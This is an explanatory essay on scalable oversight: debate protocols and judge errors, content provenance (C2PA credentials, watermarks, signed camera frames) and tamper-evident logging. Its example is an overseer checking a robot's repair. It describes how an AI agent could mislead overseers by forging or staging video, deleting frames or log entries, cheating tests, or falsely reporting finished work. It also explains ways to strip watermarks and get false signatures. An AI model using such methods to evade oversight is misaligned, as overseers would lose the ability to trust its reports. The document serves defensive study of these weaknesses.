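Mathematical results about debate replace the human judge with something simpler. Irving and colleagues use a program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. They prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too hard for the judge to solve directly. But an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one with vastly more computing power. The paper treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers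 basic questions.

Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows what happens when the oracle is wrong. Alice states how many primes there are below 1,000 (the correct total is 168), along with the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be too, and Bob identifies a false one. They repeat this on that half, and after about ten rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

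Now suppose the judge relies on the Fermat test, repeated often enough to catch ordinary composites. Below 1,000, the test is wrong about only one number, 561. Alice, dishonest this time, claims that there are 169 primes, with 95 below 500 and 74 above. The true count above 500 is 73, so Bob challenges that half and keeps narrowing the disputed range until only 561 is left. The judge tests 561, it passes, and the judge declares Alice the winner. Although the test is wrong about only 0.1% of numbers, Alice is certain to win because the debaters choose which number the judge tests.

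With perfect play, then, debate produces the answer implied by the judge's own checks, including any mistaken ones. How much a mistake matters depends on the question. If the question had been whether there are more than 150 primes below 1,000, the mistake about 561 would not have changed the answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put a number on this sensitivity. Suppose that swapping the oracle for a slightly different one changes the probability of each of its answers by at most *δ*. Their protocol for judgements that involve chance requires that

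change in the probability of the final result ≤ *K* × *δ*

for some fixed *K*. If *K* is 5, an error of one percentage point in each judgement can move the result by at most five points. But a convincing forgery is a large error. It can turn a certain "open" into a certain "closed", which makes *δ* equal to 1, and the bound then rules out nothing.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving accepts that judges will be consistently wrong about some questions. He looks for ways to structure the whole computation so that its result is still correct if a small share of the judge's answers are wrong, whichever answers those are. This suits a compromised pumping station much less well than a judge with scattered blind spots, because one program that writes every camera file can make all the answers about valves wrong at once. *An alignment safety case sketch based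 on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, also limits its argument to uses of AI that can tolerate some errors, so it doesn't cover opening a housing under pressure.

The reasoning between the observations can also contain hidden errors. Alice may split a claim into sub-claims so that exactly one is false and neither debater can feasibly work out which. Bob may suspect the argument but cannot point to the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob instead assigns a probability to each sub-claim. If one of 20 is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each 95%, and the conclusion no longer looks certain. If his estimates contain errors that Alice cannot find either, she cannot exploit them. The method's guarantee applies when tiny changes in these probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

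In the valve case, this would let a debater call the frame 60% likely to be genuine without having to prove it was forged, but it would give no grounds for choosing 60% over 95%.

### Quotations that software had checked

Experiments on debate with human judges have mostly used written texts, where a reliable oracle is easy to build. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered difficult questions about passages they had not read. Two human experts who had read the passage argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

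Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Software compared each quotation with the original passage and marked it verified only if the words matched exactly. With these debates, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help.

Quotations were checked against a true passage that the experimenters held and the debaters could not alter, so a debater could quote selectively but could not pass off an invented sentence as verified. The results are good evidence that people can judge a debate when a trusted channel connects them to the facts, but not that they can judge the dispute over the valve, where the debaters disagree about the channel itself. An experiment on that kind of dispute would let the dishonest debater forge some of the verification marks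 and measure how quickly the judges' advantage disappeared.

### If nobody can recognise tampering

Christiano argues that debate and amplification don't help if no efficient test can detect tampering behind a predictor's convincing footage and the best way to plan is to use such a predictor. In that case, unlike Alice, who knew that the valve was open, the debaters cannot find the fact they would need to argue about. These methods might fail harmlessly, by producing AI systems that are safe but less capable than their rivals. He warns, though, that a large enough gap in capability could be catastrophic unless developers coordinate.

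He writes that recursive reward modelling can succeed where debate fails, but only if people and AI systems working together can protect the sensors from manipulation, even if the attacker can plan with such predictors and the defenders cannot. He finds this very plausible, but adds that it probably requires substantial further assumptions about the world. The method has this extra chance because it rewards measured outcomes, so a sensor that nobody can fool would supply the missing fact without anyone needing to recognise tampering inside the predictor.

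Christiano has two reservations about relying on this. If a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a dataset, an AI system that took control of the data centre could rewrite every reading later. He is also uneasy about a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and only the defenders' physical advantage stops them.

### Checking an answer one already believes

A judge with reliable sources can still be unreliable. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 106 people work through 48 hard questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, whose answers they knew were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

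GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, they would have done at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after doing their research. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But experts judged that only 39% of the checks GPT-4 suggested for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

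Finding no contradiction in an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right if a search would probably have found none even if it were wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a lay researcher would find a contradiction for only one wrong answer in five. Finding none should then raise the chance from 75% to about 79%. If the AI system also controls the records that the researcher searches, the researcher may never find a contradiction, in which case the chance should stay at 75%.

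An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to debate. GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could chat with it freely answered 69% correctly. People who also read one AI-written argument for each possible answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

Both experiments used models from 2023 and very simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say the results show little about scalable oversight in general, but their point about comparisons is more lasting. The experts in the study with the 74% result had to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so trusting them was a poor strategy. But a capable model that chooses its own answer is usually right, so it is hard to do better than trusting it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had outperformed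 judges who were simply given the answer a frontier model had chosen.

### Ten reports with one assumption

The overseer may also have to combine many pieces of evidence, each sound on its own. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Together the papers look reassuring, but they may all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how such models work.

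An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%. Each paper is certain to look favourable if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of looking favourable if it is. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would look favourable whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times as high.

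Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods do not handle this well. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument in which one false step is decisive, but there may be no false step in any of the ten papers. The methods also assume that one person can judge each small question correctly, but experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is. Irving and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2018 when they suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They were unsure whether this would work when the strength of the evidence as a whole is not simply the sum of its parts.

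Shared sensors cause the same problem, as when one program produces the files for two cameras. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI agents make such overlaps more likely because copies of a model share their training, and that agents can produce more reports than anyone has time to trace to their sources.

### Code, proofs and text

A good reply to these worries is that much of the work people give to AI agents doesn't depend on observing the physical world. Agents write programs, prove theorems and summarise documents, and a reviewer can often recheck the product without trusting camera footage. Debate suits such work well because the judge can test some claims directly. If Alice says that a function fails on an empty list, the judge can run that case on a machine that neither debater controls.

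The reply is strong even when the agents are unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues cite experiments with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. An overseer who only read the agents' reports would often have been misled, but rerunning a protected copy of the tests would have exposed the false reports, since no program could pass.

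Forged evidence is therefore a minor concern for a theorem in Lean or a program with a full and correct specification. The reply is weaker when the overseer needs to know what an agent did as well as what it produced. Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database. The overseer can read the agent's script and run it on a copy of the data, but needs a log to find out whether the agent ran the same script last night, whether it deleted the old backups, and which other files it opened.

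Cost also limits what an overseer can verify. An overseer can recheck the code for an experiment in minutes, but repeating a training run that occupied thousands of processors for a month costs as much as the original. Reviewers will usually accept the recorded results or repeat only a few. If 10% of an agent's reported results were false, repeating 20 chosen at random would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one, but most of the false results would go undetected.

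Some questions also can't be settled by a clear test. Whether a set of questions really measures a model's honesty, for example, is a matter of judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think safety research depends heavily on such judgements.

Text is the least secure of the three. Software can confirm that a quotation matches a document, which settles most disputes about a novel. But if the robot wrote the maintenance log, debaters could verify every quotation from it and still mislead the judge about the valve.

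## Signed recordings, edit histories and watermarks

In the debates about written passages, judges could trust the quotations because the experimenters held the original text. An overseer who receives a video from a distant robot has no original to compare it with. The nearest substitute is a signed record that the camera makes when it captures the video, such as a Content Credential. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found, maintains the standard for these credentials. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined how far people can rely on it.

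### How a photograph gets its credential

Suppose the pump robot's camera unit supports Content Credentials and photographs the new seal. A program in the unit, called the claim generator, first collects assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as that a camera captured it at 14:05 and the camera's model.

The claim generator then ties the assertions to this particular file by computing a hash of the file and storing it as another assertion. The hash leaves out the part of the file where the credential will go, since adding the credential would otherwise change the hash. The generator lists all the assertions in a single claim, each with its own hash, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together are called a manifest, which is normally stored inside the file.

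The manifest also includes the certificate for this key. Anyone can set up a certification authority, so verification software keeps a trust list of the ones it accepts. Since 2025, C2PA has run a programme that checks products and authorities against the standard and maintains an official list. Certificates expire, so a manifest can carry a signed timestamp, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

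If an engineer later crops and brightens the photograph, the file no longer matches the camera's hash. An editing program that supports the standard therefore writes and signs a second manifest, which refers to the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", lists both edits, and contains a hash of the new file. The camera's manifest stays in the file, so after several edits the file holds a chain of manifests that leads back to the camera.

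To validate the file, the overseer's software looks for a signed manifest, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate is on the trust list. It then hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the newest manifest. It can also check the signatures on older manifests, but it can't recompute the original photograph's hash from a cropped copy, because some of the pixels are gone. For the file's earlier history, the overseer relies on the editing program to have checked the original when opening it and to have listed its own changes accurately.

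The chain also needs every program that handles the video to support the credentials. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) reports on a meeting of broadcasters in Tokyo in October 2026. Since 2025, Sony had sold a camcorder that signs video, and Adobe Premiere can preserve the credentials through an edit, but newsrooms' specialist editing programs cannot. One recommendation was that broadcasters measure how many credentials survive their own workflow.

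### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that the file was signed with a key that has a trusted certificate, and that the file has not changed since. For the pump, this would reveal whether someone had swapped the clip in storage or edited the gauge in the footage during transmission, unless they could also get a trusted signature for the altered version.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the assertions are true. It covers the words "captured with a camera" just as it covers the pixels, so if the claim generator attached those words to an AI-generated picture, every check would still succeed. Young and colleagues write that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. A credential also doesn't show that the scene was what it appeared to be, since a camera that works correctly will still sign a picture of a pump that has a cracked seal but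 has been wiped down.

A missing credential proves even less, since many websites and apps discard credentials and anyone can delete them. After Android Authority stripped the credential from an AI-edited photograph taken on a Google Pixel 10, neither the phone nor the Content Credentials website showed any sign of AI. The only remaining clue was that the photograph had Pixel 10 camera details but no credential. The Pixel 10 signs every picture its camera app takes, so such a photograph has either lost its credential or never came from that phone.

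### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks and fingerprints can help when a file has lost its credential. A watermark is information embedded in the content. A visible one, such as a logo in the corner, is easy to crop out or copy. An invisible one makes slight changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but a program called a decoder can read. It may hold only an ID number that points to a manifest in a database. Some invisible watermarks are deliberately fragile, so even mild editing breaks them, which reveals that the file was changed. Others are robust, meaning they should survive compression, cropping and some deliberate attacks.

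Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged. Software computes a fingerprint, called a "soft hash", from a coarse version of the picture, so a resized or lightly edited copy produces the same fingerprint or a very similar one. A database of fingerprints can show that a picture probably came from a known original. Different pictures sometimes share a soft hash, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. Fingerprints are especially unhelpful for checking a pump, because the method is designed to ignore small edits, and two photographs that differ only in the position of a gauge needle may have matching fingerprints.

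*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without noticeably spoiling the content. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can do two things. The first is to tell whether an altered version is still of good quality. The second is to make small random alterations that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead to practically any other version of similar quality.

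An attacker can remove a watermark by repeatedly making small changes to the content and keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random choice among all good versions, almost regardless of the starting point. A useful detector must rarely raise false alarms, and if it flags 1% of good content that has no watermark, it will also flag the attacker's result about 1% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermarking method the generator used.

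Zhang and colleagues removed three watermarks for AI-written text in this way, with little loss of quality. The theorem doesn't mean that every watermark is easy to remove, because the process may take many rounds and judging quality automatically can be difficult. But the first assumption should become easier to meet as AI models improve. Young and colleagues also cite attacks that removed nearly all the watermarks from images and audio while barely affecting quality. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints.

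If a picture has no AI generator's watermark, that is poor evidence that it is real. Finding a watermark is better evidence that AI was involved, though somebody may have added it to a genuine picture.

### The combinations that justify confidence

Young and colleagues also worked out what a verifier could conclude from all three methods together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which an online service creates the media and signs it in a secure data centre, then keeps databases linking each watermark and fingerprint to the right manifest. The credential check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Of the 75 combinations, Young and colleagues count 60 as possible given known attacks and errors.

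Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, and each of them fits one of two situations. In one, the file carries a valid manifest whose hash matches the file. In the other, the watermark leads to a manifest in the database whose hash matches the file.

| What happens to the signed file | What the verifier finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid manifest with a matching hash | High |
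| A website strips the manifest but leaves the content alone | A watermark leading to a stored manifest with a matching hash | High |
| An app strips the manifest and compresses the content | A watermark leading to a stored manifest, but the hashes differ | Low |
| An editor removes the manifest and damages the watermark | Only a similar fingerprint | Lowest |

Both routes to high confidence require the hashes to match exactly, since the watermark can only recover a lost manifest, not replace it. This standard is strict enough that if the pumping station's software compresses the signed video to send it over a slow connection, the overseer's copy falls into the low-confidence group even though nobody has tampered with it. Young and colleagues suggest showing only high-confidence results in public verification tools, because people may read too much into weaker ones, and giving forensic investigators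 access to the rest.

### Why the camera is harder to trust than the data centre

The favourable conditions fit an AI image generator in the cloud much better than a camera in the field. Confidence is therefore highest for synthetic pictures whose makers are willing to label them, but an overseer mostly needs to confirm that a picture is real.

In a data centre, the administrators who run the signing service have good reasons to run it honestly, and users can't tamper with it. Most other devices are fully controlled by their owners. On an ordinary computer, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the claim generator. Special hardware can stop anyone from copying the private key, but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using the key on the device. The signature then proves that the file has not changed since signing, but very little about what happened before.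 Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device cannot support high confidence.

They consider the problem more manageable on phones, which can isolate the signing program from other apps and from the phone's owner, and can send cryptographic evidence that the program is running unmodified. PCs are the hardest case because making them secure would mean rewriting most applications, and perhaps also protecting the connections from each sensor. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard introduced certificates that reflect how secure a device is, so that verification software can distinguish a hardened camera from a laptop. As of January 2026, there was no guidance on how to show this difference to the people who have to use it.

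A camera's credential still has some value when the camera is offline. Young and colleagues want verification tools to display valid credentials from offline devices, with precautions against overreliance, because people often record important events where there is no internet connection.

### Real pictures that look synthetic, and the reverse

An attacker can also mislead people without breaking any cryptography. Young and colleagues describe "reversal attacks," which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic.

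An attacker seeking the liar's dividend can try to discredit a real photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to it, which takes little effort. The tool then adds an accurate credential and watermark recording that AI modified the picture. If a verification tool shows only "AI-generated or modified", viewers may suspect the whole picture. For example, a contractor whose robot has cracked a pump housing could circulate a copy of the genuine photograph in which AI has retouched a patch of bare wall. Anyone who checks this copy will find a correct AI label, which gives some apparent support to the contractor's claim that the photograph is a deepfake.

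The proposed remedy is for the verification tool to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that AI changed, so that the overseer can see the crack was there before the edit. This works only if websites preserve the full manifest and viewers look at it.

In the opposite attack, someone uses a stolen certificate to sign an unlabeled AI-generated picture, along with an assertion that a camera captured it. Verification software will reject the picture if the theft is known and the trust list is up to date. Until then, it may display the false assertion as a high-confidence result, which is worse for the viewer than having no credential.

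Unsigned metadata offers a simpler way to deceive, because anyone can edit it. Someone could easily put today's date on an old picture of a flooded pump room. Young and colleagues point out that laws requiring platforms to display "provenance data" may lead them to display unsigned metadata too, as if it were as reliable as signed data.

### Cameras that signed what they had not seen

In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authenticity service for the Z6 III and revoked the certificates it had issued, after a photographer showed that the camera would add a valid credential to a picture from a file that had none. The camera's software signed the picture without establishing where it came from, so producing the false credential required neither stealing a key nor breaking the signature scheme.

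Revoking a whole set of suspect certificates works, but it also takes away the proof of photographers who did nothing wrong, because a verifier has no good way to tell the genuine photographs signed under those certificates from the forged ones.

The next failure involved a system with a better security rating. In September 2025, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, then the highest that C2PA defined, and that among mobile apps, only those on Android could reach it at the time. The security researcher David Buchanan targeted the app for that reason. In August 2026, he published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), with a valid credential describing it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. A YouTube video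 that no camera had recorded also received the label "captured with a camera". Google appears to have removed the label the same day.

The demonstration showed that someone who gains full control of an Android phone can obtain valid signatures for arbitrary images. Buchanan did this without extracting the private key from the phone's security chip, because a compromised phone can make the chip sign whatever it is given. The phone's security report didn't reveal the problem because it covers things like whether the official operating system started and which updates are installed, and an intruder who takes over after startup can leave those unchanged.

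Google can fix flaws in software, though Buchanan found that public tools for taking over fully updated Pixels existed at the time. Attacks on the hardware are harder to stop, and Buchanan believes there is no realistic way to protect phones people already own from them. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because a security update stopped the initial version of the attack on one cheap Samsung phone. Even when known flaws are fixed, governments and forensics companies can keep undisclosed ones in reserve, and they are among the forgers a credential most needs to stop.

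This weakens the Microsoft study's relatively favourable view of phones, which cited Google's announcement. A Pixel credential is still some evidence, because most people who send a photograph have not compromised their phone, but it is much weaker evidence when the sender controls the device and has a strong reason to deceive. Buchanan also writes that language models have helped people find ways to take over phones faster than Google can release fixes. A capable AI model running a robot might therefore be able to find a similar flaw in the robot's camera unit.

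### Apple Reference Image

In August 2026, 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* described code in a test version of iOS 27 for an unreleased feature called Apple Reference Image. Apple has since released the feature, which it announced on 9 September with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). The phones went on sale on 18 September. Users have to switch the feature on, and it works only for photographs taken with the main camera. At launch it was unavailable in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

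Apple's new mode differs from a Pixel credential mainly in when the signing happens. A phone camera normally processes the sensor's raw data heavily before there is a picture to sign, so a compromised operating system could substitute other data. According to Apple's security engineers (Apple, 2026), the image sensor in the new mode restarts in a protected state and signs the pixel data itself, before the operating system receives it. A separate security processor signs details such as the zoom setting, which cannot alter the pixels. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

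According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, which processes data without letting even Apple see it. The system checks the signatures, confirms that the sensor and the security processor belong to the same phone, and develops the negative into a viewable JPEG with a final signature. Viewers can compare this reference image with an edited version. They don't have to trust a chain of editing programs to report what they did, as they do with Content Credentials.

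Apple also dates photographs differently from Google. Google's phones rely on an isolated clock, which Google (2025) says keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. An iPhone instead collects signed time tokens from Apple's servers, about every 15 minutes on average. The negative includes the latest token from before the photograph and another obtained afterwards. If the tokens are stamped 14:00 and 14:16, the photograph was taken between those times.

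Under this design, a compromised phone could keep an old token or delay its request for a new one, but either would only widen the interval. It cannot obtain a token before it is issued, so it can't pass off last night's picture of a dry pump room as one taken this afternoon. Losing the connection also makes the interval less precise. A phone that is offline from 14:00 to 20:00 can show only that the picture was taken at some point in those six hours.

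If Apple finds a fraud, it can revoke a single image or every image from one sensor, a much more selective remedy than Nikon's. Private Cloud Compute also gives each image a confidence score based on whether it has the characteristics expected of an image from Apple's camera hardware.

In theory, this closes the gap that Buchanan used, since an attacker who controlled the operating system could no longer put false pixels under a valid signature with that control alone. The evidence so far is mostly Apple's own description of a system less than three months old, and the Pixel app also had the best available rating until someone attacked it. To protect photographers, Apple's design also prevents outsiders from telling whether two reference images came from the same phone. This is valuable to someone documenting abuses in a dangerous place, but it limits the design's use for overseers, who want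 to know that a picture came from the camera at pump 4 and not from some other genuine iPhone.

### A photograph of a screen

Before Apple released its system, Buchanan predicted that it would push forgers towards "the optical domain", for instance towards photographing a screen. The forger displays a synthetic picture and photographs it with a trustworthy camera. The sensor measures real light, the signature is valid and the time is correct. Apple's promise that a reference image faithfully shows what the sensor captured also holds, because the sensor captured the screen.

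A confidence score that looks for the marks of genuine camera hardware would presumably not help much against a photograph of a display, because the camera is genuine. A camera that also measures depth can help more. Sony, for example, offers news organisations a service that uses depth information recorded at capture to check whether the subject was a solid scene or a flat display. This makes forgery harder, but someone with enough time could build a physical model of the scene.

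This is the same trick as holding a picture in front of the SmartVault's camera. A signature made inside a camera can't guard against it, because the signature covers only what happens after light reaches the lens. Physical deception may even be the easiest kind for a robot, because it has arms and is alone with the pump.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on those who make synthetic recordings, whereas secure cameras try to certify real ones. Companies that provide generative AI systems must, as far as technically feasible, mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

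In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market when the marking duty begins until 2 February 2027 to comply. Whether those generators must already mark their output depends on what Parliament and the Council decided about the proposal. A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how companies can comply. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to finish the code by about June 2026. The draft called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique was sufficient.

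Layering makes sense because the second route to high confidence in the Microsoft study depends on it. The phrase "technically feasible" also matters. Young and colleagues criticise a Californian law for aiming for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Current methods cannot meet that standard and, if Zhang and colleagues' assumptions hold, no watermark can.

These duties give an overseer limited protection. They make it more likely that a careless fake will carry a label, for example when an employee fills a gap in a maintenance report with a picture from a commercial generator. They do little about a system that makes its own frames with an openly available model, which may add no mark. Requirements for cameras would help more with the pump. The Californian law will require manufacturers of cameras, phones and recorders to let users include provenance data,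 but only on devices produced from 2028.

### Signed frames from the robot's camera

Suppose the overseer of the pumping station now receives video with every frame signed by the camera unit. A member of the public looking at a news feed can't treat a missing credential as a warning, because most files on the internet have none. The overseer can require a signature on every frame from this camera, so a forger gains nothing by deleting the credential. The overseer can also accept a single certificate instead of a long public trust list, and refuse edited copies.

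The signature's value depends on who can get the camera unit to sign. The robot in the earlier example finishes 80% of its repairs. Suppose that after an unfinished repair, there is a 10% chance that its software would send a convincing forged video, and a 2% chance that it would send genuine footage that looks convincing anyway, perhaps because the robot had wiped the pump dry. Then *f*, the chance of convincing video after an unfinished repair, is 0.12.

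| What the signature achieves | *f* | Probability that the robot finished |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's software can get any frame signed | 0.12 | 0.971 |
| Only frames from the sensor get a signature | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| Only frames from the sensor get a signature, but the robot stages the scene whenever it would have forged the video | 0.12 | 0.971 |

The overseer would see the same valid signatures in all three rows. An overseer who assumed the middle row was true when one of the others was would estimate a 0.5% chance that the repair was unfinished, when the actual chance was 2.9%. The last row is a real possibility for a robot trained on approval, because training that no longer rewards it for forging frames can still reward it for leaving a pump dry but with a cracked seal.

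To rule out the first row, the overseer needs a camera unit that the robot's main software cannot modify or command to sign, ideally one whose sensor does the signing. A signed time no earlier than the start of the job would rule out last night's footage. The certificate identifies the camera but not the pump in front of it, so the overseer still needs a way to confirm that the robot was working on the right pump.

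Signing each frame separately also allows frames to be removed unnoticed. At 30 frames per second, the two-minute video should have 3,600 frames. If the robot deletes the 900 in which the seal slipped, the remaining signatures stay valid. Consecutive numbers inside the signed data would expose the cut, because frame 2,101 would follow frame 1,200. If the robot pauses the camera instead, the numbering continues without a gap, and only signed capture times from a clock outside the robot's control would show the interruption. The overseer would then know that thirty seconds were missing, but not what happened in them.

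## Logs that reveal later changes

Consecutive frame numbers expose a cut in signed video, but the log of an AI agent's actions is often an ordinary text file, and anyone who can write to it can delete a line without leaving a trace. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that most agents keep plain log files, which malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. They attacked four popular open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. By sending messages through a chat channel, they tampered with the logs of all but one, Nanobot. The other three were OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, whose developers had made security their main goal. They counted an attack as a success if it worked once in three tries, and they left out coding agents, whose environments are usually more tightly controlled.

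Stricter file permissions would stop some of these attacks, but not someone who runs the log and has a reason to change it. Tamper-evident logs are designed for that case too. They let anyone who kept a small piece of earlier information detect changes, but they don't prevent them.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest design is the hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

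*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. The pump log below has three entries, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are usually 32 bytes long).

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes "Seal seated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05 Housing opened | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
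| 2 | 14:11 Seal slipped | 9c07 | 52de |
| 3 | 14:20 Housing closed | e4b8 | 1d93 |

If the robot changes only the text of entry 2, the stored hash 9c07 no longer matches it. If the robot also replaces that hash, entry 3 and every later entry fail the check, because e4b8 depended on 9c07 and each later hash depends on the one before it.

But the formula involves no secret, so a robot that holds the whole log can recompute every later hash in a fraction of a second and produce a valid chain describing a repair in which nothing slipped. An overseer can detect this with a checkpoint, a recent hash kept by somebody outside the robot's control. An overseer who saved e4b8 at 14:20 will notice that the log now ends in 1d93. A checkpoint reveals changes only to entries that precede it.

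### Dating a document by its neighbours

A checkpoint is more useful if other people can trust its date. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the bound laboratory notebook, where dated entries follow one another with no blank pages. In the digital version, a client sends a document's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never receives the document and doesn't need to store anything.

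The service could still collude with a client and sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore include details of the previous request in each certificate, and have the service tell each client who made the next request. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it before certificates that other clients already hold. To post-date one, it would need details of requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious checker would follow.

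Publishing the current hash makes it much harder to rewrite the chain undetected. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). To hide a change to the chain behind a printed hash, Surety would also have to replace the printed copies of the newspaper.

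Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company could list the hashes of each day's documents and timestamp the list in the evening. They expected this to work because people rarely know on the day which documents will turn out to be incriminating. I wouldn't expect it to work for the pump, because the robot's software may detect at 14:11 that the seal has slipped, and it would then have until evening to change the log.

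 That reasoning carries over only if checkpoints leave the building faster than the software can notice a failure and act on it.

### Keys that change after every entry

A robot that loses its connection for six hours can't send checkpoints during that time. Bellare and Yee (2001) and *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey) address this with secret keys that change over time. The changing keys are meant to stop someone who breaks into the machine later from rewriting what it logged earlier.

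In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine shares a secret key *A*₀ with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with that key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

tagⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *h*ⱼ)

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds only *A*₅₀₁. Hashing it gives the later keys, but nobody can reverse the hash to get *A*₅₀₀, so the intruder cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the earlier entries. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

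Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after a takeover, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can reveal that entries are missing, but preventing their deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They also point out that the scheme is unnecessary where a fast, reliable and secure connection is always available, because the machine can send each entry to the trusted computer as it is written. Many AI agents work in data centres with such a connection, where promptly copying entries to a separate machine is simpler than using evolving keys and gives more protection.

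### Cutting off the end

An intruder often wants to delete the most recent entries, since those describe the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and show that the two earlier schemes don't stop it. If the intruder deletes entries 491 to 500, the remaining 490 still have valid hashes and tags. The intruder can't continue the log from there, because the key for entry 491 is gone. But the shortened log looks like that of a machine that has logged nothing recently, and the trusted computer doesn't know how many entries to expect.

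Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to keep a single running tag for the whole log. The machine combines each new entry's tag with the running tag, then erases the entry's tag and the previous running tag. The intruder finds a tag for all 500 entries and cannot recover the tag for the first 490. The drawback is that checking one entry requires checking the entire log.

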